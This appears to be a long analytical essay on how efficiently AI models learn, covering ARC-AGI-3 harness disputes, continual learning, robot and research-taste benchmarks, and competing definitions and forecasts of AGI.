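Astra's two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from the same model with different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

The standard harness shows the model the game and asks for the next action. The model's written reply carries over to the next turn, so it can leave itself notes, but its hidden reasoning does not. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. When the conversation grows too long, it also condenses the older part instead of dropping it. These are some of Astra's scores at different reasoning settings:

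| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra did better with reasoning switched off and a good memory than with maximum reasoning effort and only its notes. With reasoning off, it had little hidden reasoning to keep, so much of the gain probably came from a fuller record of earlier moves.

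The Foundation at first refused to use any special harness for its official scores, because it held that a future AGI should not need outside help with each new task. Its own trials supported this policy. With a harness that researchers had built around a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported much better results in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. But they tested only the public games, which are easier, and when a game's score was low they reran it with a second model and kept the better result.

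OpenAI made a different complaint in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It argued that the official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol forget its reasoning after every action, and that two general settings fixed this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3 per cent and compares it with the official 7.8, which would be nearly a fivefold increase. The tripling in OpenAI's title fits better with the 13.3 per cent that Sol had scored on the public games, so the 38.3 was probably a public score too, and not comparable with Opus 5's 30.2.

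Chollet largely accepted the argument about settings. He said that general settings are fair if every customer can use them, but that a harness is not allowed if someone made it for the benchmark or put knowledge of the benchmark into it. He admitted that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, but thought this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

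I think the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, because they did not forget their reasoning after every move. The standard harness is better for comparing models with one another, and it also shows how well a model chooses what to write down. Neither harness supplies knowledge of the games, so the higher score is still evidence about the model's learning.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared this figure with Sol's 7.8 per cent. The comparison was unfair because Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's 99.9 per cent did not. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

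### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

TNW also reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9 per cent score. ARC Prize did not agree, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The organisation had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. In September it gave two further reasons: the games have a narrow format, and their rules and goals are fixed, whereas the real world is complex and open-ended.

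No set of games could establish that a system meets the Foundation's definition, which requires the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can. Games can more easily show that a system does not meet it. The scores below 1 per cent in March showed this for those models, tested in that way, because people could learn the games and the models could not. Astra's score removes that counterexample but does not rule out others. The Foundation can still look as if it is changing its standard, especially as it is already preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

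In December 2024, Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is reasonable, but it depends on how thoroughly people search for such tasks. If the designers of ARC-AGI-4 fail to find any, there may be none, or the designers may have considered only tasks that can be done on a screen.

### One rule, five uses

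A skill has to work across a range of situations, but a solver who produces the right grid in an ARC puzzle has used a rule only once. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models could do more with the rules. For each of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, they set five further tasks:

1. Write a program that carries out the rule.
2. Look at five pairs of grids and decide which ones follow the rule.
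3. Make up a new pair that follows it.
4. Repair a pair that breaks it.
5. Work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

The five models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Those three solved 84 to 89 per cent of the original puzzles. But the five models succeeded on all five further tasks for only 21 to 58 per cent of puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below each model's ordinary score. The ranking also changed. Gemini and Claude were about equal on the original puzzles, but Gemini was 20.6 points ahead on the five tasks together. On 50 new puzzles that no model could have seen, the models passed all five tasks only 1 to 8 per cent of the time.

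Part of the drop follows from arithmetic, since a model with a 90 per cent chance of success on each of five independent tasks passes all of them only 59 per cent of the time. Beger and colleagues found that the models did better than they would have if the tasks were independent, because some puzzles are easy in every form and others are hard in every form.

They also looked at puzzles for which a model wrote a correct program but then failed another task. In about a fifth of these failures, the wrong answer matched the model's own program, so the model had probably followed a slightly different rule consistently. In the rest, the answer broke a rule the model had given correctly elsewhere.

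Each task took place in a separate conversation, so the model had to work out the rule from the examples five times, while a person would work it out once and remember it. The experiment therefore measures how reliably a model can infer a rule and use it in different ways, but doesn't directly show whether it can reuse a rule it has already inferred.

Another result from Beger and colleagues suggests that ordinary unreliability is the main problem. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. Giving it five different tasks exposed at least one failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, compared with 20.2 per cent when it was given the same kind of task five times, so most of the failures would have appeared without any change of task.

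There is also no human score for comparison, because Beger and colleagues did not test ordinary people on the five tasks. They only showed each new puzzle to two or three members of their own team. People also make mistakes, and the models had the most trouble recognising wrong answers that people had produced. On the new puzzles, the models accepted between 47 and 71 per cent of these as correct.

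The models were older than Astra and mostly ran at low reasoning settings. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 had also scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, where reuse matters because later levels build on earlier ones. Opus 4.7 finished its first level by luck, the kind of success without understanding that PotARCin is meant to expose. Astra could hardly have finished nearly every level of every hidden game by luck, so it must have carried many rules from one level to the next, at least within a single game.

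### What the games leave out

A person can finish a game of ARC-AGI-3 in less than half an hour, and a model does not have to remember anything afterwards. Many human skills take months or years of practice, and later progress depends on retaining what was learned earlier. A violinist can understand in a minute how to play a scale in tune but then spend years learning to do it. How efficiently a system learns in the first few minutes may therefore be a poor guide to how efficiently it would learn over years.

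The games also offer only a few possible actions, each works exactly as intended, and nothing moves until the player has finished thinking. A welder, by contrast, has to react within a fraction of a second and can't undo a mistake.

The games involve no other people, so they do not test learning from social feedback. In a game, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas two customers may react to the same apology in opposite ways without saying why. The player also knows when they have won, but a manager may never find out whether a decision was right.

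Finally, the score doesn't include the cost of computing. Astra learned from fewer actions than people did, but its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games in that set. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. It estimates that the electricity a brain uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per game.

The price of running such systems may fall quickly. The system in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. It used an open model on a single graphics card, with no internet access and a nine-hour limit. It learned each game only from its context and from files in which it recorded rules, failed theories and useful scripts. However, Frieder built it specially for the competition, so its score reflects human preparation as well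 as the model's learning.

Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that one might also want to measure efficiency by the computation, time, energy or risk involved in learning. The best choice depends on the skill. Counting attempts and ignoring computation makes sense for a trainee surgeon, but not for a system that can practise in a simulator.

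## Learning practical skills after training, 2025 to 2026

Most jobs require continual learning, which means continuing to acquire lasting skills after the main training has ended. A trainee surgeon, for example, still knows in June what a colleague explained in March. ARC-AGI-3 does not test for this kind of retention, because a model can forget each game as soon as the game ends.

### Three places to keep a lesson

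Suppose a language model keeps a small firm's accounts, and the manager explains that one supplier's invoices cover two departments and need splitting. The model's developer or harness can keep this lesson in any of three places:

| Place | What it retains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The manager's exact words, usable at once | Everything, when the conversation ends; details, when the harness condenses a long one |
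| Notes and memory files | Whatever the model wrote down, for as long as the file exists | Anything the model overlooked or could not put into words or code |
| The stored parameters | Patterns that nobody can put into words, with no space taken up in the prompt | Possibly other skills; people also cannot easily read or delete the lesson |

Notes can work extremely well when the lesson is short. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun et al., 2025) let models keep a running file of useful methods while they worked through a series of problems. One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10 to 99 per cent after it found that a short Python program could solve the puzzles and saved the program in its file, but few jobs can be done with one short program.

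Longer notes bring a different problem, because a model can lose most of their content when it rewrites them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that rewrote its whole file of notes after every step. By step 60 the file had 18,282 tokens and the model's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite cut the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the model got with no notes. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by having the model add and correct separate entries instead of rewriting the whole file.

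### Catastrophic forgetting

Updating the parameters looks closest to what people do, but training a network on a new task can ruin its performance on old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers, and then to add 2. After a single round of practice on adding 2, its answers for adding 1 got much worse.

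A network with only two parameters, a and b, shows why. It multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. It has learned to give 2 for the inputs (1, 1), using a = 1 and b = 1. A new task requires it to give 3 for (1, 0). Because the second input is 0, b has no effect on the answer, so training changes only a, from 1 to 3. The new answer is right, but (1, 1) now gives 4 instead of 2.

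The network could do both tasks, since a = 3 and b = −1 gets both right. Training on the new task alone could not find that solution, because it leaves b unchanged. Training on both examples together would find it. This remedy, called rehearsal, works for large models too, but the developer has to store the old data, or something like it, and keep paying to train on it.

Another remedy is to change as few parameters as possible. Lin and colleagues at Meta tried this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Their model has a large table of memory slots and uses only a few of them for each token. When it learns new facts, training changes only the slots that those facts use much more than ordinary text does. The model's score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts, by 71 per cent after a popular method that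 trains only a small set of added parameters, and by 11 per cent after training only the selected memory slots. The model learned the new facts just as well with the last method.

That is a large improvement, but the model was learning facts, and a skill may not fit into a few slots so neatly.

Even facts can be hard to train into a model's parameters. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues tested a small model on questions about passages it could no longer see. After training on the passages themselves, it got 33.5 per cent right, barely better than before. They then had the model write its own study notes on each passage, trained it on those notes, and rewarded it for notes that led to better answers. The score rose to 47 per cent. But when the model studied one passage after another, it gradually lost what it had learned from the earlier ones. A person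 with the passage in front of them would answer nearly all such questions correctly, and so would a good model with the passage in its prompt. This is one reason developers rely so heavily on prompts and notes.

### Patel's argument about on-the-job learning

Dwarkesh Patel thinks this weakness explains why companies have found it hard to replace workers with language models. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), he reports spending over a hundred hours building small tools with them to help produce his podcast. The models were often better than an average person at a task the first time, but they did not improve with feedback as an employee would. He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to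 play from those instructions without ever having touched the instrument.

One reply is that people waste a lot of learning, because every new accountant spends years learning what thousands of accountants already know. A company can train a model in accountancy once and copy the result to every instance. If so, it matters little whether the model learns slowly.

This reply is strong for skills that many people use. If training a model in one skill costs $50,000, the cost per person is five cents for a skill that a million office workers need, but about $17,000 for a task that only three people in one laboratory do.

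Patel's December 2025 essay concentrates on tasks of the second kind. One of his examples is a biologist who decides whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody will build a separate training programme for every small task in the working day. He argues that people are valuable because they can do these tasks without such programmes.

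Patel is right that most jobs include many such local tasks, but custom training is not the only way for a model to handle them. A model that already knows what macrophages look like may need only a few labelled slides in its prompt to adjust to one laboratory's methods. The main dispute is therefore over how well models can handle local tasks using prompts and notes, and Patel expected progress on this to be gradual. He thought AI laboratories would release a step towards continual learning in 2026, much as GPT-3 was a first step in learning from prompts, but that matching people might take another 5 to 10 years.

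### Robot control

A test from November 2026 is close to Patel's saxophone lesson. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model gets five consecutive practice episodes, each in a new scene. It keeps only the files it has written, which can contain notes, code and reusable procedures. It is then scored on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details. It starts each one from a fresh copy of those files, so it cannot carry anything over from one scored attempt to the next.

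OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in all 30 episodes of three tasks: playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. In the other seven tasks, it succeeded in 31 of 70 episodes. Across 90 episodes of loading a dishwasher, all the models tested put a total of only five dishes in the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

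Written instructions work for the toy piano, although Patel's analogy suggests they should fail. This is partly because the instructions can include code. A model can rerun its own program and get the same finger movements again, which a saxophone student cannot do with the previous student's instructions. A toy piano is also much more forgiving than a saxophone, since pressing the right keys in the right order is enough. Loading a dishwasher requires continual small corrections as a plate slips or catches, and these are harder to write down as a fixed procedure.

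Five practice episodes is very little, but the models already knew much of what they needed. They could read music, add, recognise a checkmate and write control software. The success rate does not separate this earlier knowledge from what they learned in practice. Comparing a model's score with and without the files it wrote would show how much it learned from practice.

Results also depend on how the model is connected to the robot. Before the humanoid test, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. In such a system, the controller supplies most of the motor skill and the model decides how to use it, so success is weaker evidence of how quickly the model can acquire a motor skill.

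To teach a robot a new task, someone usually operates it by remote control hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings, according to a roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Two newer methods instead leave the language model's parameters unchanged. RoboICL, from Samsung and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, puts a small number of demonstrations into GPT-6 Astra's prompt, along with a running record of the robot's recent actions and their results, according to Sina's Chinese-language report on RoboICL (2026).

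The other method relies on saved files. Le Fil Robotique's *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) describes how a model explores with a real robot, writes code for a task, corrects the code after seeing what the robot does, and stores its experience and the working code for later tasks. The system averaged 91.1 per cent success on eight real handling tasks and 84.4 per cent on 42 tasks from a robotics benchmark. This is among the best evidence so far that a model can build up practical skills after training, because the stored code from one task helps guide its exploration of the next.

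Models also continue to improve quickly from one to the next. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. General language models now take the first two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. This is evidence against the view that models trained largely on text cannot learn skills that leave few traces in text. Even so, Playground reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

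### Research work

AI research should suit language models better, because code and experimental results are already in a form they can read. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents finish the tasks that its researchers hand to them, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these success rates:

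| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks. Suppose agents succeed at 70 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones. If a fifth of the tasks are easy, the overall rate is 22 per cent. If researchers learn what agents are good at and make three fifths of the tasks easy, the rate rises to 46 per cent without any change in the agents. OpenAI's task mix did change, and the success rate varies a lot by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring a training run but failed at 75 per cent of tasks writing the code that runs finished models.

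Better models surely explain some of the rise too, since OpenAI released several between March and October. But neither explanation involves an agent improving by doing its job. The October agents knew more when they started work, and the researchers may be the clearest case of learning on the job, since they got better at judging what to delegate.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgment but credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with helping to generate key insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

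Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) measures one part of that judgment, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them. Its eight new, open-ended AI research tasks remain secret so that no model can train on them. The model being tested decides which experiment to run next. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs the experiment and reports the result, so better programming gives a model no advantage. The run ends after 40 hours of computing on a high-end chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

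TasteVal scores researchers on how efficiently they use experimental computing, so one who reaches an expert's result with half as much counts as having twice the expert's taste. The baseline is the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts, at least two of whom tried each one. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The uncertainty is large because there were only eight tasks, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

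Of the tests in this section, this one comes closest to measuring sample efficiency on realistic work. The model starts with wide knowledge of AI research but has to learn the answers to these problems from a limited number of experiments. It learns them more efficiently than good human researchers do. The test does not show whether the model would use anything it learned on the first task in the eighth, as a person would.

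How fast models are improving at this depends on the measure. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final results show no such acceleration, with a doubling time of 14.6 months. Both can be true because research usually has diminishing returns. If doubling the computing power improves a result by only two points, a model that gets two more points from the same experiments counts as twice as efficient.

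### Judging research proposals

In TasteVal, an experiment tests each idea within hours or days, but a decision about which research project to fund cannot be checked that quickly. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could make such decisions about AI safety research.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly confident in their comparison and the scores differed by at least two points. Models then had to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each pair. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the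 preferred choice 77 per cent of the time.

Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models and published the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). Two of the models scored near chance, and Astra scored below chance, although it led the humanoid test the same month.

The rerun is only weak evidence that newer models have worse judgment. In the original test, leading models had already scored from about 41 to 60 per cent. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually give a score in that range, so even Fable 5's result could be luck. Fable 5 did better on a set of 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, picking the researchers' favourite 69 per cent of the time, which is hard to explain by guessing. Baig and colleagues suggest that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers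 it.

The human figure also calls for caution, because researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before the discussions. Researchers working alone would therefore hardly have beaten the models. The answers counted as right are also opinions, since someone would have to carry out both proposals to find out which was better.

To get around this, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. This standard is more objective, although it penalises a model for a good idea that nobody tried.

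A model taking TASTE is never told whether its choices were right, so it learns nothing from the task and relies entirely on earlier training. That training probably contained little of the relevant feedback, since research groups seldom publish the proposals they turned down or explain why. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* also notes that the internet has few examples of such decisions and that there is no reliable signal to reward, but its author still expects AI to acquire the skill. TASTE gives no reason to think this is impossible, but it shows that a model can be excellent at problems with a checkable answer and still be unremarkable at choosing between research plans.

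### What slows learning besides the learner

Some of the delay in learning a skill doesn't depend on how clever the learner is. Suppose a manager wants to know which of two interview methods finds better employees, and half the people hired by the first method turn out well, compared with 60 per cent of those hired by the second. To detect that difference reliably, the manager needs to see how about 390 people hired by each method turn out. At eight hires a year, this would take almost a century. A genius with no relevant knowledge about interviews would need nearly as many hires, because a smaller sample doesn't contain enough information.

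Using many copies of a model can speed this up a great deal. If 100 copies each hire eight people, they can collect the evidence in a year, plus the time it takes to see how the last employees do. Copies would also learn faster about rare events. A nurse might see a certain drug reaction once in five years, but 1,000 copies working on different wards would together see one about every two days. The copies would have to pool what they learn, which brings back the difficulties with notes and parameters. However many copies there were, they still couldn't learn how rejected applicants would have done unless the company hired some of them.

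Other processes take a fixed time. A plant breeder who can grow one generation a year needs ten years for ten generations. Thinking a thousand times faster would save only the few days a year the breeder spends on decisions. Copies could try more crosses in each generation, but they could not start the second generation before the first had grown.

Better judgment can still reduce the number of generations. If a model chose crosses 2.3 times as efficiently as a good breeder, to borrow the figure from TasteVal, it would need a little over four years instead of ten. That is much faster, but still slower than what forecasters usually mean by "quick". The model might also avoid most of the wait by studying earlier breeders' records, because acquiring a skill people already have does not require repeating every experiment that led to it.

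Learning is also limited when mistakes are expensive or harmful, even if the learner could practise quickly. An early attempt at painting wastes only a little paint. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with very good results after five iterations. Nobody would let a robot surgeon learn this way on patients, because its early mistakes could injure them.

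Simulation is the obvious answer to this problem, and it can also remove the waiting. Kyle Vedder, a robotics researcher, argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robots will follow the path of language models, first imitating recorded examples and then practising by reinforcement learning. The robots will practise in a simulator that engineers build from measurements of the real world. This seems promising for the dishwasher, because a simulated robot can drop a million plates overnight and the physics of plates is well understood.

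However, a simulator contains only what somebody knew how to put into it. Engineers can simulate a plate because they know the laws it obeys. To simulate an angry customer accurately, they would need to know how customers react to different apologies, which is most of what the learner is supposed to learn. A language model can play the customer, and practice with it may well be useful, but the learner would also pick up the model's mistakes about people.

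Thinking faster helps a model least when the knowledge it needs isn't written down. If only the warehouse staff know which promises the company can keep, a model has to ask them, watch them work, or make promises and see what happens. It can do all three, and it can ask all the staff on the same afternoon. Asking works for anything people can explain, and recordings of their work can capture some of what they can't. But the staff may not be willing to explain if they expect the model to take their jobs.

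## How forecasters define "sufficiently smart", 2018 to 2026

Forecasters who expect a sufficiently smart system to learn any job have to say how smart that is. A model that still can't predict which promises the warehouse staff will keep after a year of working in an office may have lacked practice or help, or it may not have been smart enough.

The claim that a sufficiently smart system could quickly learn any human skill is empty if "sufficiently smart" means smart enough to learn the skill quickly. It would then be true by definition, even if nobody could ever build such a system. No experiment could count against it, because a defender could say that any system that failed wasn't smart enough.

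A forecast needs a threshold for "sufficiently smart" that we can check before we know whether the system learns the skills in question. One example is the claim that any system that scores 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 can learn any office job in six months. This may well be false, but an employer could test it by giving GPT-6.2 Astra, which has reached that score, six months to learn bookkeeping.

The threshold can also be too high to be useful. If a system counts as sufficiently smart only once it can do every human job, it has none left to learn, and the claim no longer helps predict one ability from another.

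Some predictions are too vague to check. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the term more precisely so that the prediction can be checked, and puts its chance of coming true at around 6 per cent.

### The thresholds in use

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends only on performance, regardless of how the system acquired its skills. It also doesn't specify how to measure "most". A system that did all office work and no physical work might pass if we counted wages but fail if we counted workers. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd reads the definition more strictly, as requiring employers to prefer an AI for almost any job.

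A question that Barnett (2020) posted as *When will the first general AI system be devised* on the forecasting site Metaculus is much more exact. A single system has to pass four tests, which Manifold's question of the same name copies in full:

- Pass for human in a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio, while judges try to expose it.
- Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions.
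- Answer at least 75 per cent of questions correctly in every subject of a large set of exam questions, and 90 per cent on average.
- Solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

These are all tests of performance. The model car comes closest to a test of learning, because the system has to follow instructions, but a developer could still train a robot on that kit for a year. The question excludes a bundle of separate specialist programs, like Muehlhauser's Kludge AI. But as Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* points out, a rigid model that can't create new capabilities for itself might still pass.

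In 2023 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed a scale based on time. A system counts as a t-AGI if it outperforms most experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. The time limit applies only to the experts. A one-second AGI gives better snap answers than experts, and a one-month AGI does better at month-long projects.

A scale like this lets forecasters find out early that they are wrong. Ngo guessed, very roughly, that t would grow tenfold every year and a half from one second in 2023, reaching 100 seconds by spring 2026. Progress in software has been far faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80 per cent. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a METR estimate of 3 hours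 and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026. This estimate is only for software, though, while Ngo's scale covers most cognitive tasks.

Ngo's threshold measures performance, but meeting it depends more on learning as t grows. One reader described spending a month or two designing a new kind of lidar, a device that measures distance with a laser, and developing concepts that nobody had put on the internet. A system could match that work only by learning about the device as the engineer did. Summarising a 10,000-page book might also take a person a month, but it requires much less of this kind of learning. So tasks with the same t can differ greatly in how much they test learning.

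Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI", also from 2023, classify systems by how many tasks they can do and how well they do them. A general system is "competent" if it matches the median skilled human and "expert" if it matches the 90th percentile. The tasks are non-physical and include metacognitive ones (thinking about one's own thinking). Todd counts learning from long experience among these, so the levels test learning, but only as one item on a long list. Aguilera Briones (2026) reports in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that DeepMind rated leading language models "emerging", the first level, but that rating predates the models of late 2026.

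*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from a well-established theory of human cognition, adapts human tests for each, and weights them equally. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent. The models did well on knowledge but had critical weaknesses elsewhere, above all in long-term memory storage.

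That finding matters more for the claim about learning than for the score. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on long-term storage would forget each day's work unless someone built it a good system of notes, yet it would score 90 per cent, which sounds close to AGI.

These thresholds also all depend on which humans we compare the system with. The LessWrong forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that requiring an AI to do anything *any* human can do in effect requires it to be a genius. A commenter suggested comparing the AI with the median human after one month of training for each task. The post's author preferred to give the person appropriate training and the AI the same. This standard comes much closer to a learning threshold, because the AI no longer has to know a company's private procedures before its first day.

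Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and found that the result depended on the definition of AGI. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on task performance but failed under DeepMind's levels, the psychometric score and Chollet's learning efficiency. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the learning efficiency result relied on ARC-AGI-2 scores from 2025, which newer systems have far exceeded.

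### One criterion, two opposite forecasts

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, uses performance in one job to predict learning in the rest. The argument has two steps:

1. To match top AI researchers, AI systems probably need to match people at most basic mental abilities, including learning from reasonably few examples.
2. Systems with those abilities could probably learn most other things quickly.

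This avoids the circularity, because a company can check whether its AI does research as well as its best staff without knowing whether that AI could learn to practise law, and the conclusion could turn out to be false. Greenblatt doesn't require the AI researcher to be an expert in everything it improves. Human researchers have made models better at creative writing without being great writers themselves.

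The first step is the weak point, because Greenblatt requires the AI's learning to compete with a human's only after counting its structural advantages, such as running many copies. Suppose a system needs 50 times as many experiments as a human researcher to learn the same thing, but can run 100 experiments in the time a person runs one. In an AI laboratory, it learns twice as fast as the person. In a law firm that handles eight mergers a year, it has to learn from the same eight mergers as everyone else, so it learns at a fiftieth of the human rate. Even if such a system did excellent research, we could infer little from that about how fast it could learn law.

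TasteVal is some evidence that leading models do not rely only on sheer numbers, since Claude Opus 5.5 got more out of each unit of experimental computing than the best human attempts. But all eight of its tasks were in AI research, so they don't show whether this efficiency carries over to law.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay first titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", uses the same criterion but reaches the opposite forecast. It argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, and puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000.

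Its main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. After studying records of human games, AlphaStar played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. The essay generously assumes 23 years of practice for a human professional, which still means people learn more than 2,500 times faster. Some top players also suspected that AlphaStar's win rate stopped improving because opponents who met it repeatedly learned to beat it, while it could not learn from them.

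The essay gives five reasons why more data and computing won't close this gap:

- Scaling up reinforcement learning as much again would take five times the world's current electricity generation.
- Models can't learn from video as well as they learn from text.
- Nobody has the data for many skills. Psychotherapy sessions, for example, are private.
- Real work keeps changing, so a skill has to include adapting to change.
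- Language models had read almost everything, yet had never produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 have refuted the last of these. The AlphaStar comparison is also much weaker now, because Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 from fewer actions than most people need. The point about private data still holds, although a system that learns from few examples would need less of that data.

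Even in 2025, the number was hard to justify. A footnote says the essay isn't claiming that learning from video is very unlikely to be solved within seven years, only that "we have no idea when it will be solved". Someone with no idea when the obstacles will be overcome can't be 99.9 per cent sure that it won't happen by 2032.

The essay also says that a system that can't adapt from a small amount of data can't do research as a human does. The essay and Greenblatt both hold that research ability comes with efficient learning, though Greenblatt's first step makes the connection in the opposite direction. They disagree about whether AI will soon have both abilities.

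AI systems have since done original research in mathematics. Either the systems learn from little data better than the essay allowed, or original research requires less of that kind of learning than Greenblatt and the essay supposed, perhaps because a proof checker can reject millions of bad attempts. The second possibility would also undermine Greenblatt's inference, because excellent research would no longer be good evidence of fast learning elsewhere.

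### Why two forecasts from 2026 differ by 22 years

Comparisons of AGI forecasts often mix different milestones. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) charts forecasts of a "superhuman coder" alongside forecasts of AI that can do 99 per cent of remote work. Its author admits that the comparison is very debatable, and that people often change their own definitions between forecasts.

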